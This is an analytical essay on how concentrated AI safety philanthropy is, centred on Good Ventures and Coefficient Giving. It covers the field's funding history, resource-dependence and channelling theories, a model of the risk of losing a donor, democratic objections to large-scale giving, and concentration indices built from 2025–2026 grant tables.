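# The dependence of AI safety work on a small number of wealthy donors

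## What AI safety work is and who began to pay for it

AI safety consists of research, policy work and training that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, especially catastrophe or the loss of human control over AI systems. Non-profits and university groups do much of this work and depend heavily on donations. Most of the philanthropic money has come from a few very rich people, above all Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Such donors are patrons, people or families whose own fortunes supply a large share of a field's or an organisation's money.

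Dependence on a few wealthy donors raises the questions of whether it changes what the field works on, whether it makes the field less credible to outsiders, and what happens to organisations when a donor leaves. Any of these problems can occur without the others. For example, a sceptical legislator may distrust a grantee even if its donor never interferes, and a donor with excellent judgement can still lose a fortune in a week.

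The definition above is narrower than the plain meaning of the words. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simpler account, on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems belongs to the field, including work on biased hiring software. They find this account appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk. In practice, a separate community, usually called AI ethics, does most of the work on discrimination, transparency and power, while the AI safety community concentrates on extreme risks. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish the two communities in roughly this way, but warn that the distinction misdescribes many people in both. The choice of definition affects any claim about money, because a broader field has more funders and so looks less dependent on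 any one of them.

### What the organisations do

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, sorts Coefficient Giving's grants in this area into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do. Its main tool is the model evaluation, a structured test of whether a system has a dangerous ability or tendency, such as skill at breaking into computers. Safeguards are the technical methods and policies that would keep a dangerous system from doing damage, and capacity means people and institutions.

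Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes several grantees that do this work. Percy Liang's group at Stanford University built Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that evaluators now run on leading models before release. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, works on safety protocols that should hold even if the model is actively trying to get round them. The think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security have studied how to enforce rules through AI chips and how to stop thieves from copying a trained model. MATS, a training programme, pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers, and BlueDot Impact runs online courses. Epoch AI collects public data on how fast AI is advancing, which many of the other grantees rely on.

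### Why they live on gifts

The usual explanation is market failure. A company that makes its models more capable is rewarded quickly and keeps the reward, while the risks are uncertain, may be years away, and fall largely on other people. Coefficient Giving (2025) made this argument when it announced its new name, calling safety and governance "classic cases for philanthropic investment". As a funder, it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is standard economics and is consistent with how hard it is to find customers for safety work.

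AI safety work is hard to sell to individuals because the public benefits from a warning about a dangerous model whether or not anyone has paid for it. Governments buy some of the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, has a contract with the European AI Office but describes it as a small part of its income. Wealthy donors have also supplied some of the money for public research programs. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Coefficient Giving provided $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024.

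AI companies could easily afford to fund safety work, and they employ safety researchers of their own. But an outside evaluator that lives on fees from the companies it evaluates has a conflict of interest. METR has not taken funding from AI companies, though it accepts a good deal of free use of their models, and METR's *Why donate?* extends the refusal to gifts from employees of the leading companies. The policy is expensive. Elizabeth Barnes of METR points out in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the organisation has to compete on pay for staff who could otherwise work at those companies. METR avoids depending on the industry for money, but it needs donors more as a result.

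Some AI safety work can attract investors. Theorem, which develops ways to prove mathematically that AI-written code is correct, began as a research non-profit with Coefficient Giving's support and is now a start-up with investors. Businesses will pay for reliable code, but they are less likely to pay for a report concluding that they should slow down.

### How a grant is made

The money for a typical large grant comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth and goes into their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving therefore finds and evaluates the grantees.

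According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member called the investigator usually finds the potential grantee and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they are interested, the investigator spends one to three months examining what the group wants to do, what could go wrong, and what it would do with smaller or larger sums. This takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Senior staff then give or refuse "conditional approval", often within a week or two. After conditional approval, a recommendation goes to the body that holds the money, which carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision. In 2024, the median American non-profit, excluding universities, received its money 22 days after formal approval.

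A grant payment may come from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's own public charity, a separate arm that can pay for more political work, or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity where a donor deposits money and advises on its use. The name on the payment can therefore differ from that of the person whose wealth funds it. An intermediary is an organisation that chooses or passes on grants that someone else pays for. The ultimate donor is the person or company whose wealth pays for them.

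Coefficient Giving's staff have wide day-to-day discretion over grants, within limits that the donors can set. More than 99.5% of the grants that staff have conditionally approved have gone on to receive funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. But that figure leaves out proposals that never reached conditional approval, and staff have no reason to put forward a grant they know a donor will refuse. Coefficient Giving has written that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures opts not to pursue. The donors also help govern Coefficient Giving. According to its *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the four-member board of the company that employs its grantmakers, and Moskovitz is also a member.

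Some money passes through more organizations before it reaches its recipient. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, often to individuals, got about 40% of its 2022 income from Coefficient Giving. A student with a $25,000 grant from that fund may have received a good part of the money indirectly from Good Ventures without ever dealing with it.

Grants also differ in how much they restrict the recipient. An organisation's leaders decide how to spend general support, while a project grant pays for a stated piece of work. In 2023 Coefficient Giving gave the Center for AI Safety $4.0 million in general support, and gave EleutherAI, a research group, $2.6 million for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 careers guide from 80,000 Hours, which discloses Coefficient Giving as its primary funder, mentions intermediate forms,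 such as grants that cover only part of a group's work and promises of further money if the group reaches certain milestones.

General support gives a grantee more freedom, but only until the grant runs out. Although Coefficient Giving does not normally require written reports, it conducts a new investigation before renewing a grant. An organisation with one main funder has to think about that investigation well in advance.

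### Effective altruism

Many of the donors, advisers and grantees met through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how a person can do the most good with money or a career. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. People in the movement tend to look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected by other donors, and Coefficient Giving chooses its causes by essentially the same test. In 2015 hardly anyone was paying for work on AI safety, so the cause would have appealed to anyone who thought advanced AI might be catastrophic.

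The movement supplied a community as well as the argument. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It sketches a computer science student who joins a reading group, moves on to the forums, chooses a career on the community's advice and ends up building language models at a technology company. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare effective altruism's philanthropic work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and find claims to scientific and technical expertise central to all three. The overlap between funders and applicants matters more to the question of dependence than the movement's doctrine does. A donor, the donor's adviser and the applicant may have read the same books and have friends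 in common, which makes it easier to find good people quickly and harder to tell whose priorities the field is following.

The overlap is incomplete. Campos and Schiff describe Elon Musk as one of the new funders in 2015 who had weaker ties to the field's original culture, and METR's current supporters include old American foundations such as Packard and Pew.

### The patrons from 2015 to 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005. Its lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel, who backed AI safety work before outsiders would have recognised the name. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all AI safety work in 2014, on $1.75 million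 between them.

In January 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit whose co-founders included the physicist Max Tegmark. Many AI researchers had just signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI beneficial, and Musk told the institute he agreed with them. Most of the money was for technical research. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, reported that the rest would go to economics, law, ethics and policy. The institute ran an open competition for the grants.

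Coefficient Giving, then still the Open Philanthropy Project, entered the field through the same competition. Its staff worked closely with the institute while the proposals came in, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, and it added its own money. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had shared $7 million by July. The chains of payment soon grew complicated. For example, the University of Oxford's announcement (2015) describes £1 million for centres at Oxford and Cambridge, granted by the Future of Life Institute with money from Musk and Coefficient Giving.

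Spending on AI safety was still small. AI Impacts put it at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Later accounts often give a figure of about $9 million for 2017, sometimes as the amount that donors gave. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* traces this figure to the AI Impacts article, which appeared in February 2017 and could only forecast the year. The article's chart shows $10.5 million, and its text describes the 2017 data as "a very loose guess". The total also includes safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, at an assumed $300,000 each. The figure still gives the right order of magnitude. By comparison, Coefficient Giving alone reports more than $400 million for 2025.

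Coefficient Giving quickly outgrew the other funders. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017. That year it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $3.75 million to MIRI. The OpenAI grant was nearly three times the forecast for the whole field's spending in 2017, although a grant can cover several years and OpenAI did much besides safety. Other grants were much smaller. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes an initial $250,000 in 2019 for a student side project that became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and cohorts now have about 100 fellows.

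Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, became the second steady donor. He funded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grants programme in 2017 and has been the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* ranks the Survival and Flourishing Fund second among the field's funders.

Several more donors made their money in cryptocurrency, and their giving was less steady. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum network, was among the largest donors to MIRI's 2017 fundraiser and gave it another $4 million in 2021. A fellowship for young researchers at the Future of Life Institute is named after him. In 2021 that institute also received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. The funding overview leaves this gift off its chart because it is so far out of scale, and does not name the donor.

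The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By August it had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. In November the exchange went bankrupt and the fund closed.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to mark a move from serving one main partner to serving many, and it turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join. Donors other than Good Ventures had given more than $100 million on its advice in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the outside money before the renaming had gone to global health. Good Ventures was still paying for most of the AI safety work that Coefficient Giving recommended.

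## Theory: how a few donors can steer a movement

A donor who pays for most of a field's work has power over it only under certain conditions, which Emerson (1962) set out in general terms in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He thought it a mistake to call anyone "powerful" without saying over whom, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He defined A's dependence on B as rising with how much A wants something B controls, and falling with how easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B.

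Each side can depend on the other, so Emerson measures B's advantage as the difference between the two dependences. A donor who wants to reduce the risk from AI needs people able to do the work, and in 2015 very few organisations could do it. A research group with rare skills therefore had some power over its donor, and would have had much less if a dozen other groups could have replaced it.

Emerson also describes a lone lender and the many home builders who need its capital. Each builder is at a disadvantage and would welcome a second lender. Groups that rely on one large AI safety funder are in the builders' position, and those that refuse money from AI companies, as METR does, have even fewer options.

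Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) developed this idea into a theory of organisations that became known as resource dependence theory. Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* lists three sources of dependence in their account: the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over it, and a lack of alternatives. Every office needs electricity, but the power company has little discretion because, unlike a donor, it cannot simply refuse a customer. Importance depends partly on the quantity of the resource and partly on whether the organisation could carry on without it. Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008) points out that a very small input can still be critical. For example, a grant covering a tenth of a laboratory's budget is critical if it pays for the only computers that can run the experiments.

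An organisation under pressure from a funder can comply, but it then loses some freedom and, Nienhüser explains, tends to face further demands, because the funder takes one success as a sign that the next attempt will work too. It can deflect the demand, for instance by controlling what the funder finds out or by supplying its own criteria of success. It can also look for other funders, or try to gain some control over the one it has. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, rank such tactics by how much they constrain the organisation. Finding alternatives constrains it least. Inviting the funder's representative onto the board constrains it much more, because the organisation gives up some control over itself in return for a funder with a stake in its survival. Emerson adds that the weaker party can learn to want less, join forces with others in the same position, or give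 the stronger party status, which is easy to give and which many recipients value highly.

Some organisations can find alternative funding more easily than others. *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded* (2007), by INCITE! Women of Color Against Violence, recounts how the Ford Foundation withdrew a grant offer to the group, whose members quickly raised the missing sum through house parties, telephone calls and T-shirt sales. Few AI laboratories could replace a large grant that way.

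Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports resource dependence theory. Nienhüser judges it well confirmed. Davis and Cobb are more critical of the founding studies, which drew conclusions about individual companies from comparisons of whole industries. The data appeared to show competing companies sharing directors, which American law has forbidden since 1914. This was probably because the industry categories were so broad that they grouped soap makers with drug makers. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) cites Pfeffer's own worry that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. The theory is a reasonable guide to where pressure is likely, but it cannot predict what a particular donor will do.

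### Four routes of influence

A donor can use this power openly, by attaching conditions to a grant. An organiser writing in The Forge recalls a funder telling them to stand on a bridge with a sign reading "Immigrants Mow Our Lawns". The organiser thought this was a terrible idea, and saw the accompanying press conference as a distraction from the local coalition's own plans. Emails and grant agreements are the natural evidence for such influence, but they need to be read alongside the group's earlier plans, because a milestone in a grant agreement is little evidence of a donor's influence if the grantee proposed it.

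Donors can steer a movement through selection, by funding people who already hold views they favour. The donor gives no instructions, and no grantee changes course. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) found that American foundations favoured older groups, mainstream ideas and groups that avoided protest, which is the pattern that selection would produce. Edward Walker's *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization* found something similar among the charitable foundations of health companies. Foundations of drug and device makers gave a much larger share of their money to health advocacy groups than foundations of insurers and hospital companies did. Such groups raise awareness of illnesses that the donors' products treat, and they would probably do so without prompting. To establish selection, a researcher would compare successful applicants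 with rejected ones and check that the successful ones held the same views before the grant.

Self-censorship is harder to detect. A grantee drops a project or softens a report because it expects the donor to disapprove, and the donor may never hear of it. If the grantee is mistaken, the donor's money has changed the work in a way the donor did not want. The best evidence would be abandoned drafts, confidential interviews (especially with people who have left), and changes in what an organisation publishes once it has independent income. Public statements by current grantees are weak evidence either way, since a grantee that censors itself has a reason to deny it.

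Donors can also change a field by helping the groups they favour grow. Suppose two groups of ten people take different approaches to AI safety. One receives grants that let it double in size every two years, while the other stays the same size. After six years the first has 80 staff and the second still has ten, so the share of people following the first approach has risen from half to almost nine-tenths without anyone changing their mind. Growth also makes further growth easier, because students go where the jobs are and a group with a track record wins its next grant more easily. This effect would be visible in budgets and staff numbers over many years, but not in an interview with a single grantee.

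The routes are easiest to separate when a donor has a change of heart. Suppose a patron loses faith in some line of research:

- If explicit conditions were at work, grantees would drop the research soon after new terms arrived.
- If the donor worked by selection, the same people would go on believing in the research and would lose their renewals.
- Under self-censorship they would start to drift away before anyone had written to them, perhaps after a critical remark in an interview.
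- If growth was the main route, not much would happen at first, and the research would then shrink over several years relative to everything else.

Real cases will often involve both selection and fear of losing funding. A donor may choose a group for its views, and when those views later change, the group may worry that its grant won't be renewed.

Agreement between donors and grantees is no substitute for this evidence. On Emerson's account, power becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. If a donor and a research group have always wanted the same thing, the donor's power over the group has never been visible. They may agree because both found the same argument convincing, or because both came to AI safety through the same community, as many people did through effective altruism.

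A grantee can agree with its donor and still have been influenced by it. Emerson describes "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its own values until meeting the other's demands no longer hurts. A grantee that has gone through this will sincerely say that it agrees with its donor. Emerson also reports experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they cared more about it, and less when other groups accepted them. It therefore matters what a grantee believed before it received the money, and what happened when it and the donor wanted different things.

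### Channelling and movement capture

Social scientists have combined these routes into two accounts of how donors change a movement. In the first, channelling, donors change it by choosing which of its existing groups and tactics grow, which can happen without any organisation abandoning its priorities. The term comes from J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert's 1986 work on civil rights funding. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization* summarises that work as showing that elite money went mostly to moderates.

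Movement capture is a stronger claim than channelling. Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights*, uses the term for cases where private funders apply financial pressure to redirect an organisation's agenda, either by tying money to a new goal or by making an existing goal more prominent at the expense of the rest. She expects funders to have the most influence when an organisation is young, has few other possible funders, or is in financial trouble. A claim of capture needs evidence that the organisation wanted to do one thing, that the funder pressed for another, and that the organisation gave way. A table of grants can support a claim of channelling but is not enough to show capture. Many AI safety groups were young and had few possible funders in the years after 2015, so they met Francis's conditions for vulnerability, but this does not show whether any funder exploited it.

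Walker describes two common explanations for why foundation money tends to favour moderation: wealthy funders deliberately choose groups that will not threaten their position, or groups become more moderate and professional because they need the money to survive. Paperwork can have the same effect without any political motive, since only organisations with professional staff can meet demanding reporting requirements. Even a fairly light process like Coefficient Giving's is easier for a group with an administrator than for three volunteers.

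Walker thinks the debate has been too narrow because foundations also create new things. He cites Tim Bartley's research on foundations that helped build a system for certifying timber from well-managed forests. The foundations favoured certification over boycotts of timber companies, as the channelling account would predict, but they also built a new field in which protest and certification sometimes reinforced each other. This objection is especially strong for AI safety. If an organisation exists only because a donor paid for its first year, it had no earlier agenda for the donor to divert it from. It should instead be compared with the organisations that might have existed with a different funder, which are very hard to study.

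### Radical flank effects

Donors' preferences only partly determine which groups they support. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* describes how a movement's radicals can help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of its moderates. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate outside audiences consider its aims, language and tactics. Radicals help moderates when they frighten a government or donor into dealing with someone more reasonable, and harm them when the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

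Haines developed the idea by tracking the outside income of civil rights organisations, which rose for the moderates as other groups became more militant. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) review further cases, including the Texas women's movement, where moderates gained by publicly distancing themselves from radicals because this made it easier to appeal to political elites.

This makes grant records harder to interpret. If a donor gives more to a cautious AI policy institute in the year that protesters start blocking the entrances of AI companies, the increase may reflect a long-held preference for cautious institutes or a new wish to have an alternative to the protesters. The timing of the grants relative to the protests would help distinguish the two. A patron who refuses to support confrontational groups could also be either helping the moderates or weakening their bargaining position, so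 the theory alone does not show in advance whether refusing is wise.

### The mathematics of losing a donor

Even a donor who never interferes can stop giving. Suppose n donors each provide an equal share of a field's income, and each has the same probability p of stopping over a period such as three years. On average, the field loses a share p of its income, however many donors there are. The number of donors affects how far the actual loss is likely to be from that average.

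Write 1 for a donor who leaves and 0 for one who stays. The variance of this quantity is p(1 − p). If the departures of any two donors have correlation r, their covariance is rp(1 − p). The share of income lost is the average of these n quantities, so its variance is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the share lost = p(1 − p) × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical size of the swing. The effective number of donors, m, is the number of independent donors that would produce the same variance. The variance for m independent donors is p(1 − p)/m, and setting this equal to the expression above gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). The results for p = 0.1 are as follows.

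| Donors | Correlation r | Standard deviation of share lost | Effective number of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.30 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 1.7 |

With a correlation r of 0.6, ten donors give a field less stability than two independent donors would. Adding ninety more would hardly help, because the effective number of donors never exceeds 1/r.

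A correlation this high would need a common cause, such as fortunes tied to the same company or a scandal in a community they all belong to. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a single shared event determines what all ten donors do, and that otherwise each donor decides independently. Then r = 0.6, and the chance that the field loses all its income at once is about 6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single donor and one in ten billion for ten independent donors. Other patterns of departure with the same correlation would give different figures, because r determines the variance but not the chance of total loss.

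Donors also influence one another directly. In Walker's data on health companies, when the non-corporate health foundations in a metropolitan area gave 10 per cent more, the corporate foundations there gave roughly 8 per cent more the following year. This association concerns how much donors give, not whether they leave, but it suggests that assuming donors leave completely independently of one another is optimistic.

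When donors give unequal amounts, as they usually do, the same derivation works with the sum of their squared shares in place of 1/n. This sum, called the concentration index or Herfindahl-Hirschman index, equals 1 when there is a single funder. If one donor provides 80 per cent of the money and ten others provide 2 per cent each, the index is 0.644. Even if all eleven are independent, the standard deviation is 0.24, about the same as for ten equal donors with a correlation of 0.6. Small donors therefore add little stability to a field while one donor remains that large.

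The formula assumes that every donor is equally likely to leave, that donors never make partial cuts, and that no remaining donor steps in to fill the gap. The value of r is also a guess, since the field has had too few large departures to estimate it. Having more donors also makes it more likely that at least one will leave. With ten independent donors the chance is 65 per cent, so the director will spend more time looking for replacements, though each loss will be smaller. Choi, in a dissertation on non-profit finance, found that the benefit of several income sources depends on which sources they are and what the organisation does, and that a uniform policy of diversification often does harm.

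### The democratic objection

A field could have many independent donors and still face the complaint that rich people should not be deciding such things at all. Three political theorists have developed it at length: Rob Reich in *Just Giving* (2018), Emma Saunders-Hastings in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) and Theodore Lechterman in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022). They differ in emphasis, but the core of the argument runs roughly like this:

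1. Citizens of a democracy should have a roughly equal say in matters that affect them all.
2. Large gifts influence such matters, for example by paying for the experts who advise legislators.
3. This influence increases with wealth, and the public cannot vote a donor out of office.
4. Tax relief makes other citizens pay part of the cost of the donor's choices.
5. Good results do not make up for the missing say.

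The conclusion is that big giving needs a special justification, and perhaps legal limits, even when the donor is generous and correct.

Reich particularly emphasizes the lack of accountability and the tax subsidy. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan et al., 2026) estimates that American taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar that an ultra-wealthy person gives. The report comes from a think tank that campaigns for tighter rules on philanthropy and itself takes foundation money. The argument holds without the fourth premise, the tax subsidy, because a donor who claimed no tax relief would still have more influence than other citizens.

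The second premise is more convincing for some grants than for others. A paper on the inner workings of a language model binds nobody, whereas a think tank that drafts legislation comes close to exercising public power. Most disagreement is likely to be over the fifth premise. Saunders-Hastings argues that a gift can create an objectionable relationship even when it benefits the recipients, because the donor's judgement replaces theirs. Lechterman argues that some questions are for citizens to decide collectively, and that a donor who settles them takes something from the public whatever the outcome. People who judge actions by their results, as many effective altruists do, will find this hard to accept if they believe the donor is helping to prevent a catastrophe. They can add that AI companies also spend money to influence policy, so citizens would not have an equal say even if philanthropists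 withdrew. A defender of the objection can reply that this is a reason to limit both kinds of spending.

Reich does not want to abolish foundations. He argues that their lack of accountability can be useful because, without customers or voters to satisfy in the short term, they can fund risky experiments that may take decades to show results. If an experiment succeeds, the public can decide through its elected government whether to expand it.

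Early AI safety work fits this description well, since hardly anyone else was prepared to pay for research on a danger that might be decades away. But the defence depends on foundations taking risks, and Walker cites a study by Debra Minkoff and Jon Agnone which found that the large foundations that dominated funding for women's and minority rights groups were relatively risk-averse. The defence also works best when many funders are trying different things. If one patron's advisers choose most of the experiments, a mistake in their judgement affects nearly all of those experiments, unless the advisers deliberately fund approaches they think are wrong.

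## Grant records: how concentrated the money is

To calculate the concentration index, we need each funder's share of the money. The fullest recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is on its own list because it runs a website where donors fund AI safety projects in public view. The bulletin's figures below are in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
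|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser, chiefly to Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 | Staff member's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Guess from its stated plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
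| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | New joint grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
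| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Guess |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 | Ten months' grants, scaled up |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 | Multi-year pledge, averaged |
| Manifund | Funding website | 6 | 8 | Ten months' grants, scaled up |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money its predecessor had left |
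| Total | | 566 | 1,852 | |

The 2025 column is the more reliable of the two because most of its figures come from published grants or funders' own statements. But the Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly totals, so its $15 million is Manifund's estimate, and the $30 million for Macroscopic comes from an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion website. The 2025 total also includes nothing for Astralis, which gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, presumably some of it in 2025.

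Much of the 2026 column is guesswork. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Longview's $200 million was an aim stated in its hiring materials, and Longview later promised only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic's $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and work on democracy. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund lists $40 million in the table but, further down the page, reports a $25 million estimate from another of its databases.

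### The index

For 2025 the sum of squared shares is:

(409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) / 566.2² = 173,368 / 320,582 ≈ 0.54

Dividing 1 by the index gives 1.8, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. Coefficient Giving's 72% share, squared, contributes 0.52 to the index, so the other funders hardly affect it. For 2026, the index is 1,130,922 / 3,429,904, or 0.33, which is equivalent to about three equal-sized funders. Coefficient Giving's share that year is 54%.

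Coefficient Giving more than doubles its giving between the two columns, but the index falls because other donors' combined total rises more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million. That rise depends heavily on the guesses described above. The index for 2026 would be 0.44, and Coefficient Giving's share would be 65%, if the OpenAI Foundation gave $130 million instead of $250 million, Longview gave $100 million, Macroscopic put half of its money into AI safety, and Astralis stopped at the $60 million it had raised by August.

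### Correcting the figures

Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two public grant lists: $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of the $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. The lists are also revised later, and the catastrophic-risk total for 2025 fell by $12 million in two weeks of September 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Using $351 million instead of $409 million gives an index of 0.50 for 2025, and counting only the AI fund gives 0.48.

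The $1 billion for 2026 appears to be for AI safety alone, although Manifund's profile of Coefficient Giving describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general. According to Coefficient Giving, AI safety work was on track for more than $1 billion, and biosecurity had separately received over $150 million. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Manifund's source for the figure, Muehlhauser (2026) expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures and more from other donors, so if the $1 billion is wrong, it is probably too low.

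Coefficient Giving's two public lists badly understate its share of 2026 giving. They showed $287 million for the year so far, while Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, was missing from them. However, a commitment may cover several years, so a field that receives $1 billion in commitments in 2026 will not spend it all that year.

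Some money appears in the table more than once. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which also makes grants, so the same dollars can appear in one row one year and in another the next. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent $2.8 million through Manifund by November. Astralis Foundation runs *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, with Macroscopic. The traceable overlaps come to roughly $26 million in 2026, or 1.4% of the total, and removing them would raise the index by about 0.01.

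A harder problem is that most of the rows are intermediaries, while the effect of a patron leaving depends on the ultimate donors' shares. Tallinn was the only donor named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In the fund's main round of 2026, he paid $34.10 million and Moskovitz paid $29.03 million, or 46% of their combined total. Moskovitz also tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If these gifts are additional to the $1 billion, Moskovitz's share of the 2026 total rises from 54% to 56% and the index rises to 0.35.

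The change is small for the field but larger for individual grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to be the obvious second place to apply, and nearly half of the money in its main round now comes from the same fortune as Coefficient Giving's grants. But the fund has its own evaluators, twelve in 2026, so it can still approve applicants whom Coefficient Giving's staff turned down.

Coefficient Giving's row also includes money from donors other than Good Ventures. They supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025. If they also supplied a fifth of its AI grants, and each gave a small amount, Good Ventures' share of the 2025 total would be 58% and the index would be 0.35. This assumption probably overstates their share of the AI grants, because most of the outside money before the renaming went to global health. The index for ultimate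 donors in 2025 is therefore probably closer to 0.5 than to 0.35.

Advice may be more concentrated than money. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff who work on AI safety grants at the listed funders. Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. He expected a newly hired grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, close to what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. This gives a few people a great deal of power, though a few dozen grantmakers deciding separately may well fund a wider range of work than one committee would.

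### Other counts

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding, and often 80% of the funding of organisations eligible for its money. These were his impressions, formed when he had just helped to evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the two figures are consistent. If eligible organisations received two-thirds of all the money, and 80% of that came from Good Ventures, it would provide 53% of the total. The average for the field therefore understates how dependent a typical grantee is, because it includes groups that Good Ventures doesn't fund at all. Todd guessed that groups in the areas Good Ventures had stopped funding had access to only about a quarter of the available money.

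Manifund also keeps a grant-by-grant database, which it launched in August 2026 with *Announcing Trace* (2026). At launch, the database covered $2.8 billion from over 700 funders. By November it covered $3.5 billion from over 800. These are sums over many years, so they cannot be compared with the yearly figures in the table. Manifund cautions that some totals are its own guesses, and that AI does most of the sorting by cause and may get it wrong.

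Adding 800 donors who gave $50 million between them would lower the 2026 index only from 0.33 to 0.31, so a long list of funders would not by itself show that the field has broad support.

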